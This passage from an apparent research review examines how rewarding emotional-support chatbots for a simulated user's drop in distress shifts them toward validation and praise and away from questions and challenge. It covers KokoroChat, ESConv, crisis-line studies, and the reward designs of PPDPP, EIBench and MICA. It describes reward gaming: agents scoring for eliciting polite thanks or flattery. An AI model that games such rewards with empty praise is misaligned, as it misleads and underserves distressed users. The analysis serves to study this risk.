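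Star and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to estimate whether the model represented the user's distress as absent, mild, or moderate and above. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of turns with teaching (facts, skills or explanations) fell by 27.4 percentage points, from about 36% to 8%. Affirming, reassuring and normalizing became more common: validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%, the empathy label rose by 24.8 points, and encouragement by 10.4.

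Advice did not change significantly, so "less problem-solving" would be too broad a description of the change. With a very upset user, the model would be less likely to explain why friends come to resent repeated favours, but about as likely to recommend texting Maya.

The fall in teaching is the best-supported result. It also appeared in a second small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and human annotators agreed moderately well with the automatic labels for teaching. The exact size of the fall is less certain because the Llama model rarely treated a user as free of distress, which left few turns at the lowest distress level. The rise in validation is less well supported. OLMo validated in 60% to 67% of turns at every distress level, and agreement on the validation label was poor, with kappas of 0.20 and 0.33 between the automatic labels and two human annotators, and only 0.16 between the two humans.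 The models also differed on advice, which fell by 11.8 points in OLMo but held steady in Llama.

Star and colleagues worry that praise displaces guidance. In their example, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend is pregnant asks what to buy and where to find parenting courses. The model replies with a list of things to keep in mind and adds, "you're going to be an amazing dad!" The example is less clear than they suggest, because that reply is also labeled as advice. Their labels don't include one for questions, so the audit can't show whether the model asked fewer questions as distress rose.

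The result complicates comparisons of an agent before and after reward training. If training makes the agent better at calming people, it will face calmer users later in each conversation. It might then teach more in those turns without changing how it treats a user at any given level of distress. Star and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the user's messages in advance, so that both models answered the same story. The choice of stories also affects the mix of responses. Llama gave advice in 66.4% of turns on posts from a forum for fathers and in 49.8% on posts from a women's forum, and such differences between forums remained after adjusting for estimated distress.

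### Measurements on newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6, the most recent model with comparable measurements, on 3,000 Reddit posts. The model replied to each post three times, once with default settings, once in the style of a friend and once in the style of a therapist. They scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another perspective, which is fairly close to challenge) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's view of who or what was to blame).

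The friend and therapist styles both soothed more than the default. The friend style also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist style endorsed less and reframed more. In response to the quarrel with Maya, the friend style would be more likely to agree that Maya had been unfair, and the therapist style more likely to ask how the call had sounded to her. An instruction in the prompt can therefore produce the shift that people fear from reward training, or reverse part of it, so before-and-after comparisons need to use the same prompt.

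Other work from 2026 suggests that long, uneven replies have persisted. *HEART* (2026) measured how often people and models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families used fifteen strategies in their replies. The gap between the most and least used strategy was about 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the models. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, models offered an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, while human supporters offered 1.3. Counting only whether a reply contains advice would miss most of that difference. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) reports the imbalance described in its title in conversations between simulated help-seekers and models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that talks a lot may also ask many questions, so this is only indirect evidence that newer models still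 ask too little.

### Room for a shift

An agent that gives tips in most of its turns could drop many of them and still advise more often than human supporters do. If reward training replaced those tips with validation, it might correct an excess, though users would not necessarily benefit. The case for a correction is weaker for agents like the small Qwen models, which gave no more unwanted advice than people did and already validated much more.

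The chat models in Zhan and colleagues' study already asked too few questions. A reward that made them ask even fewer would leave them with less information about the user's situation, making both their advice and their sympathy less likely to fit it.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 already included some validation in 89% to 96% of their single replies, so that share can barely rise. Any further shift toward validation would have to show up as more validating sentences in each reply, or fewer sentences of other kinds.

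## Which strategies go with falling distress in human counselling

A reward for relief favours validation only if validation brings relief sooner or more reliably than other strategies. Researchers have counted the strategies used in thousands of conversations where one person supported another, and checked which ones went with falling distress. These associations are enough to judge whether validation plausibly has this advantage, though they don't establish that any strategy caused the relief.

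### Praise, advice and questions in KokoroChat

Inaba's count is the most detailed and covers all of KokoroChat, a corpus of role-played Japanese counselling sessions. Inaba used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to tag the counsellors' strategies and to score the distress in each run of client messages from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). "I'm a little anxious" scores 1, and being unable to sleep because every day is so hard scores 2. To check the model's scores, two crowdworkers scored 204 of these runs. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises small differences less than large ones, was 0.677 between the two workers, and 0.611 and 0.650 between each worker and the model.

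The change in distress is the average score in the second half of the session minus the average in the first half, so a negative number means relief. Inaba calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between this change and each strategy's share of the counsellor's utterances. A negative correlation means that sessions with more of the strategy tended to bring more relief.

| Strategy | Correlation with change in distress | After controlling for first-half distress |
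|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | −0.201 | −0.200 |
| Suggestions | −0.130 | −0.119 |
| Paraphrase | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| Information | −0.014 | −0.001 |
| Reflection | +0.024 | +0.075 |
| Open questions | +0.077 | +0.049 |
| Closed questions | +0.126 | +0.117 |

The results support the premise for affirmation and questions. Relief was greater in sessions with more praise and smaller in sessions with more questions. The results contradict the premise for suggestions and reflection. Suggestions had the strongest association with relief after affirmation. Reflection had no clear relationship with relief at first, and went with slightly less of it once Inaba compared sessions with equal initial distress.

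The result for reflection matters because reflection is the more common kind of validation. It makes up about 20% of the counsellors' utterances, against 8% for affirmation, and under KokoroChat's definitions it includes telling clients that their feelings make sense. If these correlations reflected cause and effect, the user who fell out with Maya would be calmed by affirmation ("It took courage to ring her again") or a suggestion to text an apology, but reflection ("You sound hurt") would do little.

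All of these relationships are weak. Affirmation's share accounts for about 4% of the variation in how the sessions rank on relief, and no other strategy reaches 2%. Distress also fell by only about 0.04 points on the four-level scale, on average across all sessions, perhaps because clients often reveal the worst of a problem partway through the session.

### The same number of questions in good and bad sessions

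The people playing the clients also rated each session on 20 items, worth up to 100 points in total. Inaba split the sessions into thirds by this score. Distress fell by an average of 0.20 in the top third and rose by an average of 0.14 in the bottom third. Affirmation made up 9.9% of counsellor utterances in the top third and 6.5% in the bottom third, while questions were less common in the top third.

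The published counts don't show extra questions in low-rated sessions. Dividing the counts by the number of sessions gives the averages in the last two columns. Inaba nevertheless refers to extra questions in these sessions, and suggests they may mean that counsellors were gathering information at the expense of empathy.

| Strategy | Share, top third | Share, bottom third | Per session, top third | Per session, bottom third |
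|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 9.9% | 6.5% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Suggestions | 7.6% | 6.3% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Reflection | 20.4% | 18.4% | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Open and closed questions | 29.3% | 37.4% | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| All utterances | 100% | 100% | 52.7 | 41.1 |

Counsellors asked about 15 questions an hour both in sessions that clients liked and in sessions they didn't. In the sessions clients liked, counsellors said more of nearly everything else, so questions made up a smaller share of what they said. An agent trained on these ratings could score well by asking the same number of questions and adding praise and advice. Inaba doesn't report counts by change in distress, so it's unclear whether the same pattern holds when distress falls.

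### ESConv's before-and-after ratings

Help-seekers in ESConv rated their own distress, so no model has to estimate it. Inaba used these ratings to test whether the KokoroChat pattern would also hold for English-speaking crowdworkers. Inaba first trained a simple statistical model to distinguish the top third of KokoroChat sessions from the bottom third, using the shares of five strategies. Affirmation had the largest positive weight and questions had the largest negative weight, while suggestions and reflection had smaller positive weights. Inaba then applied the model to ESConv and compared its predictions with the change in each help-seeker's distress rating.

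The correlation was −0.072, which is statistically significant and in the expected direction, but the predictions account for about half of one per cent of the variation. The correlation is for the five strategies combined, so it doesn't show that affirmation alone went with relief in ESConv. However, any such relationship is hard to find in ESConv because Liu and colleagues filtered out many of the chats that brought no relief.

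In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings to analyse what help-seekers said. Among chats that began at the maximum intensity of 5, they compared those that ended at 1 or 2 with those that ended at 3 or 4. In their last four turns, the more relieved help-seekers expressed an average of 7.9 positive values, such as caring for others or directing their own lives, compared with 6.5 for the less relieved. Kim and colleagues take this as support for training agents to reinforce people's values, but it could equally be that people who feel better find it easier to talk about what matters to them. The analysis leaves out what the supporters did, so it doesn't show whether validation or advice brought the relief.

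### Hard cases, good moments and grateful replies

Some clients are harder to help, and that alone could explain the result for questions. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied a text-message crisis line that asks people afterwards whether they feel better, the same or worse. Among those who answered, 71% of people with family problems felt better, compared with 57% of people with suicidal thoughts. People who described their problem only briefly were also less likely to feel better. Counsellors probably have to ask these people more questions, and they may be harder to help whatever the counsellor does.

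Controlling for first-half distress only partly solves this problem, because two clients who sound equally upset can differ in how much they are willing to say. The control weakens the correlation for open questions by about a third but hardly changes it for closed questions. First-half distress is also an imperfect baseline, because the counsellor has been working for half an hour by the end of that half.

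For suggestions, timing is the more likely problem. If counsellors wait until a client has calmed down before offering advice, advice will coincide with relief even if it does nothing. In ESConv, help-seekers' average rating of the supporter's messages rose from 4.03 stars in the first part of the chat to 4.30 in the middle and 4.44 at the end. Suggestions mostly come late in these chats, so they would coincide with better ratings even if they didn't help.

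Inaba checked the timing of affirmation and found some evidence against this explanation. Affirmation early in the session already went with relief (correlation −0.101). Each extra level of distress in a client's message also raised the odds of affirmation in the next reply by about 7%, so counsellors weren't saving their praise for clients who had calmed down. However, affirmation late in the session was most strongly related to relief, so some of the praise may still have followed the improvement. Inaba ran no such checks for suggestions or questions.

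The way Inaba measured distress raises another doubt, because questions invite clients to describe their trouble, while praise invites thanks. A client might answer "What happened after she said that?" with "She hung up and I cried all evening," but answer "It took courage to ring her again" with "Thanks, that means a lot." A model would probably score the first reply as more distressed, even if the client felt no different. Kim and colleagues give a similar example from a sentiment classifier, which rated a perfunctory "Thank you" at 0.758 for positivity and a reply showing real willingness to change at only 0.583, possibly because the second admitted that change wouldn't be easy.

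The clients' ratings, which don't depend on a model's reading, were also higher for sessions with more affirmation and a smaller share of questions. But these clients were acting, and someone who believes that praise ought to help can have the character cheer up when the counsellor offers it, then rate the session highly.

### Separating counsellors' habits from their clients

Inaba reduced these problems by comparing each counsellor's sessions with that counsellor's other sessions, and found that affirmation still went with relief. When the share of affirmation in a counsellor's utterances was ten percentage points above that counsellor's usual level, distress fell by about 0.13 points more, which is less than a quarter of the typical spread between sessions. The whole result therefore can't come from better counsellors who also praise more, but it could still come from easier clients, because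 the same counsellor may find more to praise in a client who is already coping.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, illustrate this problem with the phrase "you're welcome". Counsellors write it after someone has thanked them, so it will be common in successful conversations, yet nobody would train counsellors to say it more often. To address it, they measured each counsellor's habits in one half of that counsellor's conversations and the outcomes in the other half, so that no client could influence both. They also compared counsellors only within the same shift, because the crisis line they studied randomly assigned people to the counsellors on each shift.

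Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to 4,861 counsellors, with 80 conversations each, and measured whether people rated the conversation helpful and whether it came to a proper close. Conversations in which the counsellor used more positive language had better outcomes. But most of that advantage disappeared once they separated counsellors' habits from circumstances, so there is little reason to expect that assigning people to counsellors who tend to write positively would help. For the helpfulness ratings, a habit of writing longer messages or echoing the other person's words looked more promising.

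Positive language is broader than affirmation and includes remarks such as "I'm glad you got in touch", which don't praise anyone's strengths. Still, the positive-language result is the best available warning about Inaba's result, because praise is open to the same confusion. In the closest comparison in Inaba's study, counsellors whose average use of affirmation was ten points higher had sessions with about 0.08 points more relief. That is smaller than the 0.13 found when comparing each counsellor's own sessions, as one would expect if easy clients attract some of the praise. However, Inaba measured habits and outcomes in the same sessions, so even the smaller figure may be too high.

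### Order and timing on crisis lines

A session's overall mix of strategies also doesn't show when the counsellor used each one. Althoff and colleagues compared the 40 counsellors whose clients most often felt better (success rates of 66% to 86%) with the 40 whose clients least often did (42% to 59%). Both groups dealt with similar problems and chose cases from the queue in much the same way, so easier cases probably don't explain the whole gap. The outcome data are less reliable because only 19% of the 80,885 conversations had an answer to the follow-up question, and people who left in distress may have been less likely to reply.

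Althoff and colleagues compared more and less successful counsellors by matching conversations in which people had described their situation in nearly the same words. In their replies, the more successful counsellors reflected and affirmed more. They used phrases such as "that sounds like", which check understanding without adding an opinion, 12.6% of the time, against 4.1% for the others, and they thanked or showed appreciation for the person more often (6.3% against 2.4%). They also asked directly about suicidal thoughts more often (13.5% against 10.3%).

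Althoff and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the conversations into five stages by vocabulary, from introductions to wrapping up. The more successful counsellors got through the introduction of the problem sooner and spent more of the conversation on solving it. This comparison used only conversations of 40 to 60 messages and gave equal weight to those that ended well and those that ended badly, so the difference isn't simply due to good conversations lasting long enough to reach solutions. The finding agrees with the KokoroChat result for suggestions and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel better mainly because someone has soothed them.

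A later study of a crisis line seems to point the other way. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) measured whether counsellors' messages looked back at what the person had said or pushed the conversation forward. "That sounds frustrating" looks back because it fits as a reply to only a few kinds of message but can lead almost anywhere. "Have you confided in anyone?" pushes forward because it could come at many points but invites a narrow set of answers. On this scale, reflection and affirmation look back, prompts for problem-solving push forward, and questions that explore the problem fall in between.

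Counsellors looked back more at what the person had said in conversations that people rated as helpful than in those they rated as unhelpful. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found the same pattern when they compared counsellors instead of single conversations. Yet counsellors also pushed forward less than usual in the longest conversations, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of stalling, and in extremely short ones. In the typical conversation, counsellors began by addressing what the person had said and pushed forward more as time went on.

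These two studies conflict less than they first appear to. People can find a conversation helpful without feeling better, and only about a quarter answered the helpfulness question. A counsellor can also look back at what the person has said while solving a problem. One of the study's examples of affirmation, "Those are great ways to improve the relationship", praises the person's own solutions. A counsellor who moves quickly to problem-solving and then affirms the person's ideas would do well on both measures.

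A small experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that order matters even when the mix stays the same. People chatted with two versions of a model trained on ESConv. One chose each strategy to suit the conversation, and the other drew strategies at random in the proportions found in ESConv. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the first version 56 times and the second 36 times, with 8 ties. The first version also led by 48 to 27 on helpful suggestions, but only by 47 to 39 on comforting, a gap that could easily be chance. Timing may matter less for comfort than for advice. But the random version was less fluent, so people may partly have been reacting to replies that didn't follow from what they had said.

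### The immediate cost of challenge

None of this evidence covers challenge. The best source on it is *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a study of 520 text sessions of about 50 minutes between experienced counsellors and real clients in China. It labels counsellors' strategies as either supporting, which includes questions, or challenging. The challenging category is wider than this report's definition of challenge, since almost half of it consists of inviting clients to think of new actions. Counsellors directly pointed out a client's mistaken belief or inconsistency in only 141 of 29,399 utterances.

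Clients reacted negatively to 4.77% of challenging utterances, for example by defending the challenged belief, and to 2.87% of supporting ones. They also responded to challenging more often than to supporting with what Li and colleagues call extending, in which clients start to examine themselves or describe a change in how they think, feel or act. Of the positive client behaviours, extending was most strongly related to how effective clients later said the session had been. Defending was the negative behaviour most strongly related to lower ratings of effectiveness.

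The clients' effectiveness score measured whether they saw changes they could make, had new ways of looking at the problem and felt confident about coping with it, but not whether they felt less distressed. The remark about borrowing Maya's car might therefore annoy the user but help them understand the quarrel, and still add nothing to a reward based only on distress.

Counsellors challenged clients more as the session went on. Clients were more likely to extend after a challenge if they had responded well to an earlier one, and less likely if they had reacted badly earlier, even to support.

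### From a correlation to a reward

Training an agent with a simulated user avoids some of the problems with the human data. The agent can try different replies on the same user, so difficult cases don't make questions look worse than other replies. If questions are associated with distress in KokoroChat only because counsellors ask difficult clients more of them, the reward would not train the agent to stop asking them.

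When a model wrongly scores a polite "thanks" as relief, a researcher gets a misleading correlation. If the same model supplies the reward, the agent scores higher for drawing out thanks, and training will make replies that do so more common. What the agent learns therefore depends less on whether praise calms people than on whether the model rates them as calmer after it.

The size of the human correlations is also a poor guide to how far an agent would shift. Over many updates, reward training can turn a small but consistent advantage into a large change in behaviour. It can also take an agent well outside the range seen in human counsellors. The top and bottom thirds of KokoroChat sessions differ by less than four percentage points in affirmation, and this difference does not show how a client would respond if half of the counsellor's messages were praise.

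The direction is more informative if the simulated user responds as the KokoroChat clients appeared to. An agent rewarded for reducing distress would then affirm more, make more suggestions, and devote a smaller share of its messages to questions, but it would have little reason to reflect feelings more often. It would tell the user that calling Maya took courage and suggest a text to send her, perhaps without asking how the call ended.

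## How a reward for relief changes the choice of strategy

If a simulated user calms down slightly more after praise than after a question, an agent trained on that user has a slight incentive to praise. The reward design determines whether training shifts the agent slightly or almost entirely toward praise, and whether a question can be rewarded for making a better reply possible later.

### Rewards from 2023 and 2024

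Zhou and colleagues trained their 2023 agent, SUPPORTER, on ESConv transcripts without a simulated user. A classifier scores how positive a piece of text sounds, and one part of the reward compares the agent's reply with everything the user has written so far:

r = Σₜ cos(πt / 2M) × (positivity of the reply − positivity of the user's message *t*)

The sum runs over all turns up to the current one, so the same lead in cheerfulness earns about 4.4 times as much at turn 5 as at turn 1. M is the maximum number of turns, set at 10. Zhou and colleagues wanted the agent to sympathize early and encourage later. But a neutral question such as "What happened after she said that?" earns little, even if the answer changes the whole conversation, while "I am glad I could help you" earns a lot. An older model that often repeated such lines came second on this measure.

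Another part of the reward is highest when the reply is as positive as the user's next message. Questions score better on this part, because a neutral question followed by a neutral answer gets the full score. But the next message comes from the transcript, where the user was answering a human supporter, so it can't show whether the agent's reply helped. No part of the reward depends on anything after that message.

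Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, tied the reward more closely to the user's state. Their planner, PPDPP, picks one of ESConv's eight strategies each turn. ChatGPT then carries it out in one short sentence, and another copy of ChatGPT replies as the patient. A third copy judges the result by answering "Has the patient's issue been solved?" with one of four verdicts: feeling worse (−1), feeling the same (−0.5), feeling better (0.5) or solved (1). The judge answers ten times, with some randomness, and the turn's score is the average.

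The conversation ends when the score reaches 0.5 or after eight turns, and the planner then receives the score as its reward. Each earlier turn subtracts 0.1, so the total reward for a conversation that ends at turn *n* with score *v* is *v* − 0.1(*n* − 1), apart from a negligible discount. A question that adds one turn increases this total only if it raises the final score by more than 0.1. If it changed two of the ten verdicts from "better" to "solved", the score would rise by exactly 0.1, which would only offset the extra turn.

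Ten verdicts of "better" average exactly 0.5, which counts as success in the paper's main text but not in its appendix. Under the main text's threshold, a conversation can succeed without a single verdict of "solved".

PPDPP gives twice as much reward for a solved issue as for feeling better, so it doesn't reward relief alone, and suggestions can score higher than comfort. When annotators compared PPDPP with a method that gets advice from another language model each turn, they preferred PPDPP's suggestions by 52% to 12% and its exploration of the problem by 31% to 15%, but the other method's comforting by 27% to 14%. The two systems differ in more than their training, so the reward may not explain all of these preferences. An issue also counts as solved if the simulated patient only talks as though it is.

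Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) used ESConv's distress ratings in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. They used GPT-3.5 to find places in finished chats where the supporter could have done better and to suggest what to say instead. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 then continued each chat from one of those places. Nobody had rated these new chats, so a language model estimated their rewards from examples of rated ones. The agent received the reward only at the end of a chat. In tests with people, the reward was the fall in distress on the 1-to-5 scale, so going from 5 to 2 would earn 3.

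Hong and colleagues also used the same algorithm to train an agent on chats that GPT-3.5 had written from scratch. Fifteen people talked to each agent three times. Both agents scored 3.5 out of 5 for comforting, but the one trained on the rewritten chats scored higher for helpfulness (4.2 against 2.7) and reduced distress more (1.7 points against 1.1). Hong and colleagues report that the other agent only empathized and never tried to make helpful suggestions, although it asks two questions in the published example. The test was small, but it suggests that a reward for relief can produce an agent that gives advice or one that doesn't, depending on the conversations it was trained on.

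Later systems mostly score the user's state instead of the reply's tone. RLVER, for example, uses the simulated user's own emotion score. These systems also tend to train the model that writes the replies, as Hong and colleagues did. This removes a disadvantage that questions have in PPDPP, whose planner must choose between comforting and asking in each one-sentence turn. A model that writes full replies can do both, as in "That sounds really hurtful. What happened after she said that?"

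### How a small advantage becomes a large share

Suppose an agent uses strategy *i* with share *q*ᵢ before training and *p*ᵢ after it, and the strategy earns an average reward of *r*ᵢ. With a KL penalty of weight β, training tries to maximize

Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

The new shares must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to *p*ᵢ to zero gives

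*r*ᵢ − β(log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for *p*ᵢ gives a new share proportional to *q*ᵢ × exp(*r*ᵢ / β), which is the old share multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as tilting the original model by the reward.

The table applies this formula to invented rewards for two agents. One starts with equal shares of each strategy. The other gives a lot of advice, as many untrained chat models do.

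| Strategy | Reward | Equal start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Advice-heavy start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | 0.6 | 25% | 33% | 64% | 20% | 24% | 45% |
| Suggest | 0.5 | 25% | 27% | 24% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Question | 0.4 | 25% | 22% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Challenge | 0.3 | 25% | 18% | 3% | 5% | 3% | under 1% |

Only differences between the strategies' rewards change the mix. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two strategies' shares by 1.22 when β is 0.5, and by 2.72 when β is 0.1. With the lighter penalty (β = 0.1), the advice-heavy agent still suggests more often than it validates, but it loses about two-thirds of its questions and almost nine-tenths of its challenges.

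Without a penalty, an agent maximizes its average reward in any one situation by always using the strategy with the highest reward. An agent that validates 60% of the time and suggests 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.56, and would get 0.60 by always validating. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse onto one outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. PPDPP has no such penalty. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the same collapse as β approaches zero.

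*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a penalty, any strategy the original model sometimes used keeps some share. That guarantee is weak in practice, because the share can be very small. For example, the advice-heavy agent in the table would challenge the user only about once in 180 replies.

A heavier penalty protects variety but can stop the agent from learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. This effect also varies by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a small language model on reasoning tasks with β at 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the model stayed about as varied as it had been at the start and solved 83% of problems within eight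 attempts. On another called MathIR, it solved only 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier solutions instead. A β copied from another task may therefore not be safe for a support agent.

The new mix also depends on how the KL penalty is averaged. The usual penalty averages over the new mix, but developers can average over the old one instead. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that version, in which each new share is β*q*ᵢ/(λ − *r*ᵢ), where λ is a constant. For the equal-start agent with β at 0.1, validation still reaches 64%, but challenge keeps 7% instead of 3%. If the reward gap is large enough relative to β, one strategy still makes up nearly the whole mix.

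These calculations treat all questions as equally good. When the agent writes its own replies, the penalty applies to individual replies rather than strategy labels, so training may drop clumsy questions and keep the rest. Questions can therefore become more common even if their average reward is low. Suppose half of the equal-start agent's questions earn 0.7 and half earn 0.1, so the average is still 0.4. With β at 0.1, questions would rise to 49% of replies and validation to only 36%, and nearly all the remaining questions would be the ones that earn 0.7.

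### When a question pays off later

A question may bring no immediate reward but lead to a much better reply. Training often uses a discount factor, γ, to weigh delayed rewards. A reward one turn later counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two turns later γ² times as much, and so on.

Suppose the agent has two turns with the user who fell out with Maya. If it validates twice, it earns 1 and then 0.5, because the second dose of sympathy helps less. Alternatively, it asks how the call ended and earns 0. The user admits to having shouted at Maya, so the agent suggests apologizing for that, and this well-fitted suggestion earns 2. Validating twice is worth 1 + 0.5γ, and asking first is worth 2γ. Asking wins if

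2γ > 1 + 0.5γ, or γ > 2/3.

An agent trained only on the immediate effect of each reply would never ask questions. With a discount factor of 0.95, asking is worth 1.9 and validating twice is worth 1.475. With a terminal reward for the total improvement, the values are 2 and 1.5. A terminal reward can therefore keep an agent asking questions, provided that their benefit appears before the conversation ends.

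Some rewards depend only on the next few turns. Kim and colleagues score a reply by the values the simulated user expresses in the next few messages, and their best version weights the next three equally. They also trained a comparison agent to reinforce positive emotions over the same window. With a three-message window, a question can score higher for leading to a good suggestion by the third message, but not if the benefit first appears at the fifth.

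If a reward stops at the end of the chat, changing the discount factor cannot make it count a benefit that arrives a week later. Suppose that mentioning the borrowed car upsets the user and earns −1, but leads to an honest apology and a reconciliation worth 10 the following week. The reward counts only the −1. A judge could try to predict the reconciliation, but would have to rely on what the user said before leaving. The second premise of the worry, that such a reward omits benefits that appear after the chat, is therefore correct.

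### Crediting the right reply

A terminal reward measures how a conversation turned out, but not which replies helped. GRPO, a common training algorithm, runs the same scenario several times, compares the final scores and gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. A good question gets credit when a later suggestion helps, but so does an empty platitude, and the question loses credit if the agent later says something hurtful. These errors tend to cancel out over many conversations, but learning can be slow.

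*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using a simulated user that rates after every reply how upset it is and how willing it is to trust and engage with the agent. The final score is 0 if nothing has changed and 100 if the user reaches a realistic good outcome. An 8-billion-parameter model scored −22.4 before training. Training on the final score alone raised this to −4.9, with no further improvement after about 80 steps. Adding credit for individual turns raised it to +22.4.

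The turn-level credit could still discourage questions. Each turn's score is the average of the fall in upset and the rise in engagement, divided by 100. The algorithm subtracts the conversation's average score from this, multiplies the result by 15 and adds it to the credit for the whole conversation. Suppose a two-turn conversation goes well and earns a credit of 1. The agent first asks a question, which has no immediate effect, and then makes a suggestion, which leaves the user 20 points less upset and 10 points more engaged. The turns score 0 and 0.15, with an average of 0.075. The suggestion's total credit is therefore 1 + 15 × 0.075, or about 2.1, while the question's is 1 − 15 × 0.075, or about −0.1.

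Training would therefore discourage the question that made the suggestion possible. Zhu and colleagues report that differences between turns are usually smaller than this, so a useful question would often still get some positive credit. They also found that raising the multiplier from 15 to 20 lowered the average score.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also gives each reply credit for later progress. A judge tracks how far the user is from feeling fully supported, and each turn's reward is the reduction in that distance. Half of a reply's credit depends on this immediate reward, and half on the sum of that reward and all later ones, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn. In the example with Maya, the immediate half favours validation and the other half favours the question. After the algorithm puts both halves on a common scale, the question receives more total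 credit.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with training that used the same turn scores but added them into one reward for the whole conversation. Their method did better at all four model sizes. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the score on their main test rose from 13.3 to 41.5 with their method and to 33.7 with GRPO. Giving more weight to later gains also produced longer conversations. These could leave more room for questions but needn't contain more of them, and neither comparison included a count of strategies.

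Turn-level credit also raised the model's scores in scenes where the agent must resist pressure from the user, which are the closest Zhu and colleagues come to testing whether an agent challenges the user. The model scored −21.4 in these scenes before training, −16.0 after training on final scores alone and +0.2 after training with turn-level credit. This is evidence against the idea that immediate feedback always teaches an agent to soothe. However, the score measures only the user's mood and engagement, so it doesn't directly show that the agent held its position.

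GRPO can also magnify tiny differences between conversations because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all the conversations end almost equally well, a slightly higher score can receive as much credit as a much higher one would in a more varied group. Zhu and colleagues limited this effect by setting a minimum for the standard deviation, and without that minimum their model's score fell from 22.4 to 14.4. For a support agent, the same effect could turn a barely measurable preference for praise into a strong training signal.

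### Conversations that stop early

Training conversations are often too short for a slow strategy to work. PPDPP and EIBench both limit conversations to eight turns, and in tests PPDPP's conversations reached their goal or the limit after an average of 4.6 turns. By comparison, an ESConv chat has about fifteen messages from each side, and suggestions mostly come late. A supporter who needed six questions to understand a problem would look unsuccessful under an eight-turn limit.

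The chance that the conversation ends early works like a discount factor. Suppose the conversation continues after the first turn with probability *c*. Asking Maya's friend how the call ended is worth 2*c*, and validating is worth 1 + 0.5*c*, so asking is better only if *c* exceeds 2/3. If there is also a discount factor of 0.95, *c* has to exceed about 0.70. The agent therefore has a reason to comfort first when the person is likely to leave after one unhelpful reply.

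Ending the conversation at success has a less predictable effect. If validation brings PPDPP's score to 0.5 at turn 2, the planner receives a reward of 0.4. If it asks questions instead and every verdict is "solved" at turn 4, it receives 0.7, so the reward doesn't always favour the quicker route. But the planner can learn this only if it tries the longer route during training. Once validation has ended a conversation, the planner gets no evidence about what a question at turn 3 would have achieved.

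Under the stopping rule, a merely polite reply can also count as success. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a conversation can end once the user's message includes thanks and has a positivity score of at least 0.6. The perfunctory "Thank you" that their classifier rated highly would meet both conditions.

A cap on the reward can remove the advantage of a better route. If the reward in the example with Maya were capped at 1.5, both routes would earn 1.5. The reward would then give the agent no reason to find out how the call ended, and any penalty per turn would favour the shorter route.

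### Why one strategy need not take over

The share formula describes a choice in one situation, but a support agent chooses again at every turn, after the conversation has changed. A question about the quarrel stops being useful once the user has answered it. Sympathy may help most in the first reply, and a suggestion after the facts are clear.

Suppose validation is best in a third of turns, questions in another third and suggestions in the rest. Even with no KL penalty, an agent that always picks the best strategy will use all three equally often, although it will always make the same choice in a given situation. The share of questions then depends on how often a question is the best reply, even if questions earn a low reward on average.

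Challenge is more likely to disappear. If its benefits usually appear after the chat, it may never be the reply that earns the highest reward, and an agent without a penalty would stop using it altogether. Questions could disappear too if the simulated user responded best to praise at every turn, whether or not the agent had understood the problem, because the agent would then have no reason to adapt its strategy to the situation.

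## What agents trained on emotional improvement say more and less often

Two studies counted what agents said before and after training on a simulated user's emotional improvement. Validation became more common in both. Questions became less common in the one study that counted them. Neither study shows a sharp drop in advice, and neither counted how often agents challenged the user.

### RLVER's agents before and after training

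Wang and colleagues released RLVER in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model with no special training in emotional support, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The only reward for a conversation's content was the simulated user's final emotion score.

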